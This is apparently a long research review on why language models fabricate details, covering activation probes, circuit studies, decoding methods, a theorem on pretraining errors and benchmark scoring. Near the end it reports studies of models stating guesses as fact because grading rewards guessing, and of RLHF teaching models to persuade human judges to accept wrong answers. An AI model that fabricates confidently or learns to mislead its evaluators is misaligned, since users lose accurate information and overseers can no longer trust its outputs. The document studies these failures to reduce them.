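The better probe caught 72 percent of the fabricated details in long factual texts, at a setting that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the supported ones. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, which came from Claude. A human annotator agreed with 84 percent of a sample of 50 labels, and when the researchers planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia, Claude caught 81 percent of them.

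The models themselves were much worse at reporting their fabrications. When the researchers asked two Llama models whether single sentences from their own long responses contained a hallucination, the AUC was only 58 to 68 percent, and training the models to answer this question helped very little. The activations therefore contain information about fabricated details that is mostly missing from the models' answers. The larger Llama did better than the smaller one, so today's models may be better at this.

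Acting on the signal would prevent many errors but also many correct answers. In a test on short factual questions, a program stopped Llama-3.3-70B whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. Wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 in every 100 questions, and correct ones fell from 21 to 10.

Training the adapters sometimes also changed the models' writing. With few restrictions on that side effect, Llama-3.3-70B named the wrong referee for a match but immediately added "but I cannot confirm this". The researchers present such cases as anecdotes. The same kind of training made the smaller Llama's responses worse overall, and a judge model preferred them to the original model's in only about a third of comparisons.

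### Does the signal belong to the writer?

A probe attached to one model worked almost as well on text written by another model, typically losing only 2 to 4 points of AUC. The signal therefore can't depend entirely on the process of making something up, because it also appears in a model that only reads the text. It may reflect a poor match between a detail and what the reading model has learned. The probes did about equally well within each type of detail, so the signal doesn't just mark all dates or citations as suspect. Such a signal is still a reason for care when writing, even though it isn't a record of having guessed.

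In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave an observer model a source followed by a continuation that another model had written, and trained a probe on the observer's activations at the final full stop. On news summaries with planted false details, the probe reached an F1 score of up to 0.99. On short stories whose last sentence contradicted the rest, such as a bald character going for a haircut, its best score was 0.84. The paired design suggests that half the endings were false, in which case flagging every ending would score 0.67. The probe was therefore far less reliable on contradictions than on planted details.

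O'Neill and colleagues also added the pattern their probe had found to a model's activations as it wrote, or removed it, and the rate of hallucination changed. The pattern therefore affects what the model writes and is not just a by-product that only an outside program can use.

### A familiar name with no facts behind it

Probes reveal little about how a signal arises, so researchers also use circuit studies to try to follow the computation step by step. They break activations down into features, each of which tends to be active for a recognisable concept, then strengthen or suppress a feature to see what changes. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a given person or film. Altering these features changed whether a chat model refused to answer.

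*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default for any request, promoted this reply. For Michael Jordan, features that represent familiar names suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers switched on the familiarity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

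This mechanism can fail because recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about the person. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His name had activated several familiarity features, though more weakly than Jordan's. These held back the refusal, so the model produced a plausible guess. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, it declined to answer.

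In the Karpathy case, his familiar name had weakened the warning, so the model was not writing in spite of an active one. This looks more like a mistake about what the model knows than like bluffing. Pressure for coherence isn't needed to explain the mistake either, since the question asked for a single title.

The same thing could have happened in Doug Sheehan's biography, if his name was familiar enough to prevent a refusal but the model had stored few facts about his childhood. But Lindsey and colleagues studied whether a model answers a short question at all. In a biography, the model may have stored the birth date and the first role but not one motive, so the warning would have to come in the middle of the text, where that motive is needed. They didn't test whether any feature tracks gaps that small.

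They also found signs, in one case that did not concern factual accuracy, that a model finishes a sentence it has begun and changes course only when it starts a new one. If this also holds for facts, a model that has written "She left the firm because" might supply a reason even if a warning arises after "because", but they did not test such a sentence.

The circuits are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They often had to make their interventions much stronger than the features' natural activity, and when they switched on the features for unfamiliar names, the model still did not refuse the question about Jordan.

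### Certain and wrong

A model can also show little sign of doubt when it wrongly answers a question it normally gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) kept only questions that a model had answered correctly all six times. They asked each question again after an introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project. For each model, they chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers were above this threshold, whether they measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between that token and the next most likely one, or semantic entropy.

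Llama-3.1-8B repeated these confident errors more often than chance would predict. Of those it made on trivia questions under either of two introductions, 27 percent occurred under both, compared with less than 4 percent expected by chance. One introduction described a student called Bob who only needed to pass a test, so some wrong answers may have been in character, but the child's request gave the model no such reason to answer wrongly.

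The need for coherence can explain some such errors, because the surrounding text changed and the model's knowledge did not. But the introductions contained no story that a wrong answer would have completed, so the results show only that context can override a model's knowledge without making the model uncertain.

Simhi and colleagues left out cases in which a model has learned the wrong answer. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) examines false answers that models give with unusually high confidence and finds them harder to eliminate than other hallucinations. If a model has learned a false motive from many web pages, there may be no signal of doubt.

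All the measures that Simhi and colleagues used depend on the model's output, so a probe might detect errors that those measures miss. Kim and colleagues found some support for this in 2026 when they re-tested 14 detection and correction methods. Among the methods that use uncertainty, those that read internal activations were best at detecting confident errors that persist through every rewording.

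Uncertainty-based detectors did poorly on those errors. When the instructions allowed the models to say "I don't know", seven such detectors missed an average of 50 percent of these errors, compared with 31 percent of the wrong answers to questions on which the model had expressed doubt at least once. The 50 percent figure is uncertain because the results varied widely between detectors and few of the wrong answers were of this persistent kind. Kim and colleagues also used only short questions and two small models.

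### Answer length as a detector

Some detectors may owe much of their success to answer length rather than to signs of doubt in the model. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared them with a simple measure, the average length of ten sampled answers to the same question. The table gives the AUC in percent over three sets of short factual questions.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
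| Average answer length | 72 | 71 |
| Semantic entropy | 77 | 73 |
| EigenScore, which compares activations across answers | 75 | 69 |

EigenScore rose and fell closely with length, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.89. For semantic entropy the correlations were 0.44 and 0.63.

The paper suggests that false answers are longer partly because models add context to keep them coherent, and partly because errors snowball. That would support the coherence account, but the experiments didn't test it. Refusals may instead explain part of the difference in length, because the evaluation counted them as hallucinations. The prompt asked for brief answers, and an answer like "Paris" is one word, while an apology for not knowing takes a sentence or two.

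Length is less of a problem for probes that compare details within long texts. It could matter when a response's overall score is the probe's highest value at any token, because a longer response has more chances to reach a high value. The researchers scored mathematics solutions this way and reported an AUC of about 86 percent for the simple probe on Llama-3.3-70B. If wrong solutions tended to be longer, length could explain part of that result.

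### Has anyone tested invented reasons?

None of these studies gives a separate score for claims that connect details, such as causes or motives. The probes for long texts have separate results only for other types of detail, such as dates, people and organisations. The haircut stories come closest to testing connecting claims, because the error is a contradiction between the last sentence and the others. But an invented motive usually fits the text around it, which could make it harder to detect than a contradiction.

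Another approach is to ask where a claim comes from. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) try to identify whether an answer rests mainly on the prompt or on the model's stored knowledge. Such a probe might show whether the model that called Johnny "their son" in its summary had drawn on the conversation or on a general expectation about families, but it couldn't show whether the guess was right.

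The published datasets would allow a first test of whether the probe detects false claims about causes as reliably as false dates. Claude's labels for the long texts mostly cover short details, with a median length of five tokens, but they include some longer phrases, such as one that gives Senator Henry Jackson's opposition as the reason for a failed ratification in the U.S. Senate. Someone could pick out the phrases that give a cause and test the probe on them.

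## How much depends on the way words are sampled?

Random sampling can make a model write the wrong year even when it gives the right one the highest probability. Less random decoding removes some of these errors, but language models still fabricate details when they always choose the most likely word. This method may even favour a stock detail over the true one.

### The right year and the wrong motive

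For example, after writing "Ana Ruiz ran for office in", a model might assign a probability of 0.50 to 2002 (the correct year), 0.25 to 2001, 0.15 to 2003 and 0.10 to 1998. Sampling from these probabilities without adjusting them would give a wrong year half the time, while greedy decoding would always pick the most probable year, 2002.

Temperature, written $T$, sets how strongly the program favours likely words. It replaces each probability $P(x)$ with

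$$P_T(x) = \frac{P(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y P(y)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one favours the likeliest words, and a higher one gives unlikely words a better chance. By convention, a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and samples only from those. With $p$ at 0.9, it drops 1998, so the chance of 2002 rises to 0.50/0.90, or 56 percent.

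All of this helps because the right year is also the most likely one, but a person's real motive may not be the most likely. After "She ran for mayor because she wanted to", the model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "help her community", 0.2 to the real motive, "rebuild the bridge", and 0.1 to each of two other motives. If we treat each phrase as a single word, the chances of an error are as follows.

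| Decoding | Wrong year | Wrong motive |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 63% | 76% |
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 44% | 78% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28% | 90% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

Unlike greedy decoding, beam search keeps several partial texts at each step and compares their total probabilities. Suppose that after "She ran for mayor", "because" has a probability of 0.6 and "in" has 0.4. Greedy decoding picks "because", and the model then has to supply a reason. If the most likely reason has a probability of only 0.3, that version totals 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. If "2002" has a probability of 0.5 after "in", the version with the date totals 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, so beam search gives the date and leaves the reason out. But if a stock reason had a probability of 0.6, its version would total 0.36 and beam search would choose it. Beam search can therefore avoid giving a reason when no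 single reason is very likely, but not when a stock reason is.

### Less randomness later in the sentence

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* that random sampling does more harm late in a sentence than early. A sentence can begin in almost any way, but once a model has written "Samuel Witwer's father is", few continuations are true. Their model continued with "a Lutheran minister", which was false.

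Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, lowers the top-p threshold as each sentence goes on. For the $t$-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how fast it falls and $\omega$ is the lowest value allowed. With $p$ and $\lambda$ at 0.9 and $\omega$ at 0.3, the threshold is 0.90 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth, and 0.30 from the twelfth on. A threshold of 0.59 would leave two of the four years in play, and 0.30 would leave only 2002. The threshold returns to 0.90 at the next sentence.

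To test this, Lee and colleagues had models continue sentences and checked which names in the continuations also appeared in the relevant Wikipedia article. The table shows results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters when the prompts were true.

| Decoding | Names not in the article | Variety | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
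| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

Factual-nucleus sampling achieved about four fifths of greedy decoding's improvement in accuracy, but it considerably reduced variety. The variety score counts distinct four-word sequences across ten continuations of the same prompt. Greedy decoding writes the same continuation all ten times, so the score exaggerates how dull it is. Repetition within a single text is still a real defect, and one greedy text restated the American Cancer Society's estimate of lung cancer cases until it reached the length limit. Such repetition may also have inflated greedy decoding's accuracy figure, since a text that keeps repeating itself never gets to the obscure names.

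At the same level of variety, the falling threshold produced fewer unsupported names than a fixed one. This fits the premise that randomness is worse late in a sentence than early, though a threshold that rises through the sentence would test it more directly.

If the need for coherence leads a model to supply a reason, the method could make that reason more likely to be a stock motive. In English, the reason often comes after the event it explains, so the threshold may already be low when the model reaches "because". If the stock motive is the likeliest continuation, the low threshold makes the model even more likely to choose it. The test wouldn't detect this either, because "she wanted to help her community" contains no name to look up.

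### Comparing two predictions

Contrastive methods look for words that gain probability when the model has more to go on. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) describes several versions. Contrastive decoding compares a strong model with a weak one and favours words with a high score

$$s(x) = \log P_{\text{strong}}(x) - \log P_{\text{weak}}(x)$$

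Suppose the strong model gives the stock motive a probability of 0.6 and the real one 0.2, as before, and the weak model gives them 0.7 and 0.05. The stock motive scores −0.15 and the real one, the bridge, scores 1.39, so the method selects the bridge. Both models have learned that "help her community" is likely in any text about a mayor, but only the strong model has learned something about the bridge.

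A nonsense word with a probability of 0.001 in the strong model and 0.00001 in the weak one would score 4.6 and beat both. To prevent this, the program considers only words that are reasonably likely under the strong model.

A method called DoLa similarly compares the predictions of early and late layers (the successive stages of computation) within a single model. Context-aware decoding compares predictions made with and without a source document, and favours words that the source makes more likely. Chakrabarti's variance-reducing formula also compares two models, but it holds their average disagreement fixed.

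Contrasting the two models could correct a stock motive, but only if the strong model has learned something about the real one. If neither model has learned why Ruiz ran, the method will pick out some other difference between them, and the resulting motive may be false.

### Uncertain about a fact or free to choose

A model can spread its probability over many words because it lacks a fact, such as who wrote a film, or because many words would fit, as at the start of a sentence. Top-p sampling uses the same threshold in both cases, so a threshold low enough to prevent wrong screenwriters' names also makes the prose monotonous.

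Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *REAL Sampling*, try to separate them by comparing models of different sizes. Larger models tend to be less uncertain about the next word, as measured by entropy. If entropy falls steeply with size, the uncertainty probably comes from missing knowledge. If it hardly falls, the choice is probably open. The method extrapolates the trend to an imaginary model of infinite size and subtracts that model's entropy, $H_\infty$, from the real model's, $H$. The difference sets the top-p threshold:

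$$p = e^{-(H - H_\infty)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ controls how much randomness to allow. Take $\tau$ as 2 and let both the screenwriter and the new sentence have an entropy of 2. If the infinite model's entropy would be 0.5 for the screenwriter and 1.9 for the new sentence, the thresholds are 0.47 and 0.95. A small model with 70 million parameters estimates these values, so nobody has to run the whole family of models for every word.

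Chang and colleagues tested REAL sampling on Pythia 6.9B, an open model, and had crowd workers compare continuations of 100 true prompts. The workers rated REAL sampling more factual than top-p in 26 percent of comparisons and less factual in 20.5 percent, a difference that was not significant. They rated contrastive decoding alone more factual than top-p in 31 percent and less factual in 19.5 percent. Combining the two methods gave the best result, more factual in 35.5 percent and less factual in 21.5 percent, so contrastive decoding seems to have contributed more than REAL sampling's adjustable threshold.

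REAL sampling may be least useful for motives. If no document records why Ruiz ran for office, a larger model trained on the same documents won't have learned the reason either, and its entropy will stay high. The method would then treat the missing motive as an open choice, like the start of a sentence, and allow more randomness. Li and colleagues linked high-entropy passages to contradictions in long stories, but the entropy in those passages could also reflect either missing information or an open choice.

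### Thirty-five models and four temperatures

The largest study of temperature and fabrication is Roig's (2026) *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* It tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on questions about documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The models read about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens of documents, and the whole study used about 172 billion tokens. A program built the documents from a database, so the right answers were known in advance. Some questions were traps that asked about people or things the documents never mention, or about details missing from a particular document. Any specific answer to a question about something that doesn't exist had to be fabricated.

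Roig compared temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60 percent of them, but a higher temperature gave the least fabrication in 53 percent. Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models.

That conclusion is doubtful because it rests on comparing a temperature of 0 with the best of three higher ones. If temperature made no difference, each of the four settings would be best about a quarter of the time, so one of the higher three would win about 75 percent of the comparisons. They won only 53 percent. Comparing 0 with a single higher setting, such as 0.7, would show whether raising the temperature usually helps. It doesn't always help. With 128,000 tokens of documents, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 7.7 percent of its answers to trap questions at a temperature of 0 and 9.8 percent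 at 1.

The choice of model and the length of the documents mattered far more than temperature, which typically changed a model's overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points. With the shortest documents, and each model at its own best setting, fabrication rates ranged from 1.2 percent for GLM 4.5 to 78.3 percent for a small Granite model, with a median of about a quarter. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7.0 percent with the shortest documents to 69.5 percent with the longest.

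Greedy decoding also made some models repeat themselves endlessly, which Roig calls "coherence loss". A little randomness can break such a loop. Given 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14 percent of its responses at a temperature of 0, compared with 2 percent at 1.

The trap questions are about facts, so models have no plot to complete when they answer them. Models that answer them at a temperature of 0 are also fabricating without sampling noise. This doesn't show how temperature affects the links that models invent in a biography.

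Smaller tests also found mixed effects at temperatures up to 1. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of molecules became less factual as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), the average number of detected errors in personal documents rewritten by GPT-4.1-nano fell from 2.48 at a temperature of 0 to 1.80 at 1, but the results varied so much that the paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from the trend. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no change in faithfulness for most models. The exception was Falcon-7B, whose answers on one dataset became much less similar to the reference answers. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 34 percent with greedy decoding and 36 percent with top-p for a small model answering questions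 about images.

### What too much randomness looks like

Sampling at a temperature above 1 can damage a text badly, but the damage rarely looks like an invented motive. The table of years and motives understates this damage because it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. If 100,000 irrelevant tokens equally share a probability of 1 percent at a temperature of 1, each has one chance in ten million. At a temperature of 2, their combined share rises to about 94 percent. The model then writes something that isn't a year more often than it writes a wrong year.

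Roush, Nguyen and colleagues observed this in 29 open-weight models (*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, 2026). At one point in a science-fiction story by Llama-3.1-8B, top-p kept 4 tokens at a temperature of 1 and 51,845 at a temperature of 2. The rule top-nσ kept the same 3 tokens at both temperatures. It uses the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, and keeps every token whose score lies within a set number of standard deviations of the highest. Temperature divides all the scores, and therefore their standard deviation, by the same number, so it can't change which tokens pass.

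In another test, ten models each wrote 16,000 tokens of fiction, and a judge model scored each section from 1 to 10. At a temperature of 2, text sampled with top-p was incoherent from the first paragraph. At a temperature of 1, scores fell from about 5 to about 2.5 with every rule for discarding unlikely words. One of those rules kept about 50 tokens at every step, while top-nσ kept only one in at least half the measured steps. Since scores fell by about the same amount with both, randomness is unlikely to be the main reason the stories got worse. The scores measure quality, though, not whether the details were true.

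Models working through long chains of reasoning show the same threshold. In Roush and colleagues' coding test, Qwen3.8-27B solved 61 to 64 percent of problems with every sampling rule at temperatures up to 1. At 1.3, its score fell to 51 percent with top-p but stayed at 63 percent with four stricter rules.

In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) had thirteen models reason through school mathematics problems and harder multiple-choice questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 1.3. Six of them scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower on the multiple-choice questions at 1.3 than at 0.7. In those six, far more responses ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer, while the share of wrong answers did not rise. The extra failures were therefore mostly collapsed text rather than confident mistakes, though La Rosa checked only final answers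 and could have missed false statements in the middle of a solution.

Few users will see such a collapse. According to La Rosa, default temperatures mostly lie between 0.6 and 1. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature and top-p among the settings that Anthropic's model now ignores.

### Errors without a dice roll

Comparing sampling with greedy decoding gives a rough idea of how many errors sampling adds. In Lee and colleagues' largest model, which had 530 billion parameters, greedy decoding lowered the share of unsupported names from 33.3 to 20.9 percent, so more than three fifths of the errors remained. That model dates from 2022 and was not trained to follow instructions, and the difference between the two methods may be smaller in newer systems. Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding for all their biographies, and accuracy still fell as the texts got longer.

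If a model still invents details under greedy decoding, sampling noise can't be the only cause, but the model may still be guessing. If it gave four candidate years probabilities of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, greedy decoding would write the first with no sign of doubt. Running out of facts, snowballing errors, training that rewards guessing and the need for coherence therefore all remain possible explanations after chance is ruled out.

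There is less evidence that greedy decoding favours stock details. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that greedy decoding, beam search and low temperatures can reinforce associations from training even where they are wrong. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that too low a temperature can make a model stick to "safe phrases".

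The best example comes from Lee and colleagues, who read through the errors their largest model made under greedy decoding. The model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes books similar to those of its real author, Nicholas Sparks. A familiar name from the right category had become more likely than the correct one, whereas sampling could at least have produced Sparks's name. But the need for coherence doesn't explain the mistake, because the sentence needed an author's name and Sparks's would have fitted just as well.

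For names and dates, choosing the most likely word is still usually more accurate, as Lee and colleagues' error rates show. In *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), models regenerated facts to check a text for hallucinations. Beam search detected more hallucinations than greedy decoding in most settings, so searching more thoroughly for likely text did not generally make the facts worse.

Sampling may affect motives differently, because training data often contains the stock motive many times and the real one rarely or never. If so, switching from a temperature of 1 to greedy decoding should reduce false dates more than false motives, and could make false motives more common. None of these studies counted false dates and false motives separately.

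## Does training for fluent, complete answers cost honesty?

Training sets the probabilities of possible continuations, and decoding can only choose among them. If a model gives a stock motive a probability of 0.6 and "nobody recorded her reasons" a probability near zero, it will hardly ever write the second at any normal temperature.

Those probabilities come from two main stages of training. Pretraining fits the model to a huge collection of text. Post-training then adjusts how it responds, partly through human ratings, and developers judge the result by its benchmark scores. Pretraining, ratings and benchmarks can each lead a model to state a guess as a fact. In the experiments so far, though, the harm to honesty comes mainly from rewards that ignore whether a claim is supported, and less from fluency.

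### True texts, false birthdays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek's chatbot gave another title and named Harvard as his university, and Llama gave a third and named MIT. He actually wrote *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* at Carnegie Mellon. All three invented titles are plausible, although a one-line answer has no story to keep coherent.

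Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces such errors even if every training text is true. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. We count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible errors. Then

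$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is its error rate on the test, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements. For birthdays, the middle term is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

The last term, $\delta$, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep this gap small, because whenever the two differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's fit to the text. If both terms are close to zero, and the model does no better than a coin toss on the test, almost everything it writes on that subject must be wrong.

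Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a person's birthday from their name, so it must have seen the date in training to know it. Their method goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that occur only once in a sample to approximate the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20 percent of future birthday questions will be about people whose birthday never appeared. A model that gives an answer as often as its training texts do will guess on those questions and be right about one time in 365.

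The exact bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

$$\text{err} \ge s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of facts that appear once, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If 20 percent of facts appear once and there are 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 18 percent minus $\delta$. With a million examples, the bound falls below 8 percent, so it is informative only for very large collections.

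The proof assumes clean training data, questions from the same distribution as the training examples, and only one way to write each fact. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. They also assume that each right answer is random and independent of the others, which suits birthdays but not motives. Many mayors want to help their communities, so guessing that a mayor has this motive is right more often than one time in 365, and the size of the bound doesn't apply to motives.

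None of this makes fabrication inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no such errors. Its $\delta$ is large because its output differs from the way people write, but a finished product doesn't need a small $\delta$. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, also stresses that models can abstain.

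### What the theorem leaves open about long texts

Kalai and colleagues count a biography with one or more falsehoods as a single error, though they note that grading such texts by the number of errors would be natural. A biography with one wrong date therefore counts the same as one with an invented childhood. Their theorem also gives no reason to expect more errors about causes than about dates.

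Their proof uses only the probabilities of complete texts, so it doesn't depend on the order in which a model produces the words. They therefore reject an explanation close to the coherence account, that models make errors because they start sentences they can't complete correctly, such as "Adam Kalai was born on" when the model doesn't know the date. They also point out that people speak one word at a time too.

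This argument explicitly leaves out computation, however. In Zhang and colleagues' snowballing experiments, the models went wrong because they wrote "Yes" or "No" before they could have worked out the answer. Kalai and colleagues have shown that errors would occur even if models didn't commit to answers too early, but doing so can still cause additional errors.

The theorem suggests where some invented motives could come from. A biographer who doesn't know why someone changed careers usually leaves the reason out rather than writing that it is unknown. A model trained on biographies learns to give reasons about as often as they do, even for people whose reasons were not in its training data. The model would be imitating writers who had information it lacks, though the result would look like a need for coherence.

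### A guess never scores less than a blank

Post-training could teach a model to abstain more often than people do in its training texts. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. On 100 questions where a model is only 10 percent sure, it would score about ten points by guessing and none by admitting that it doesn't know.

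Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates responses from 1 to 10. The researchers think its rubric may score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker, but not that real models guess for this reason. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. A benchmark can affect a model only if developers train on similar tasks or keep the versions that score best on it.

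As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose charging for wrong answers. The instructions would name a confidence threshold $t$, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The table works this out for a model that is 60 percent sure of one answer and 90 percent sure of another.

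| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but that is a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

Exams for people have used similar penalties for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want every question to state the threshold, because a model that has to guess the threshold can't be best at all of them. They also want the penalty in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because those benchmarks can easily outweigh a separate test for hallucinations.

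The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a comparison. With the fabrication probe, for example, Llama-3.3-70B gave 9 wrong answers per 100 short questions instead of about 55, and 10 right answers instead of 21. Under right-or-wrong grading, its score falls from 21 to 10. If each wrong answer loses one point, its score rises from −34 to 1. The version with the probe scores higher whenever the penalty is more than about a quarter of a point. At a penalty of 3 points, however, it scores −17, so a model that never answered would do better.

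### Charging for each claim

The proposal works better for a single question than for a biography. If a biography makes 50 claims, each with an independent 98 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 36 percent. If the whole text counts as one answer, a model with a confidence threshold of 0.75 should refuse to write it, although readers would probably be glad to have it.

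A grader could instead apply the penalty to each claim. Suppose a model assigns a 90 percent probability to Ana Ruiz having run for office in 2002 and a 30 percent probability to her having run because of the flood. With a threshold of 0.75, stating the date has an expected score of 0.6 and stating the motive has an expected score of −1.8, so the model would score best by including the date and leaving out the motive.

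This reward also has weaknesses. Every easy fact adds almost a full point, so a model could raise its score by padding its text with them, much as it can under F1@K. The grader also has to treat the motive as a separate claim. If it splits the sentence into only "Ruiz ran for office" and "there was a flood", the reward won't penalize the false link between them.

### What raters and reward models prefer

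Benchmarks reward guessing on questions with known answers. For open-ended writing, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the language model to score well with the reward model. If people can't tell that a motive is invented, the reward model has little chance of learning to detect the invention from their choices.

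*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that raters choose longer responses more often, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Agreement with the user's beliefs is also among the best predictors of human preference. The biases that current tests cover, according to *BiasReducer* (2026), include confidence bias, a preference for assertive language even when it doesn't reflect correctness.

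Some of these preferences may discourage fabricated details. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), preference models favour length, lists and jargon, but also broad, vague statements that cover many aspects superficially. Rewarding vagueness favours padding like "vibrant and culturally rich" over a fabricated detail like an invented audited return of 30.2 percent.

Not all reward models prefer longer answers, either. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five reward models picked the right solution to a school mathematics problem over a wrong one. The long solutions were rewrites that added explanation but kept the same answer, and they were at least two or three times the original length. The last column shows the effect of a correction for length bias.

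| Reward model | Right solution is short | Right solution is long | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

Only DeBERTa did better when the right solution was long. After the correction, it picked the right solution slightly less than half the time in both conditions, so its apparent skill had come from preferring longer solutions. The other four models tended to prefer short solutions. They might still favour a longer biography, though, because extra words in a biography usually add new facts, unlike those in a mathematics solution.

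The correction reduced the other four models' performance on short solutions by almost nothing, but other corrections have done more harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two that weakened the link between length and reward but also made the reward model worse at predicting human preferences overall. On prompts where people wanted the longer response, its failure rate more than doubled. People prefer detail partly because it is useful, and a reward model that ignores length will sometimes fail to reward useful detail.

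### Convincing people of wrong answers

If training rewards whatever raters approve of, a model might become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. For each story question, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the story. Computing students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

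The table shows how often people accepted an output that was wrong.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | predicted verdicts on such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
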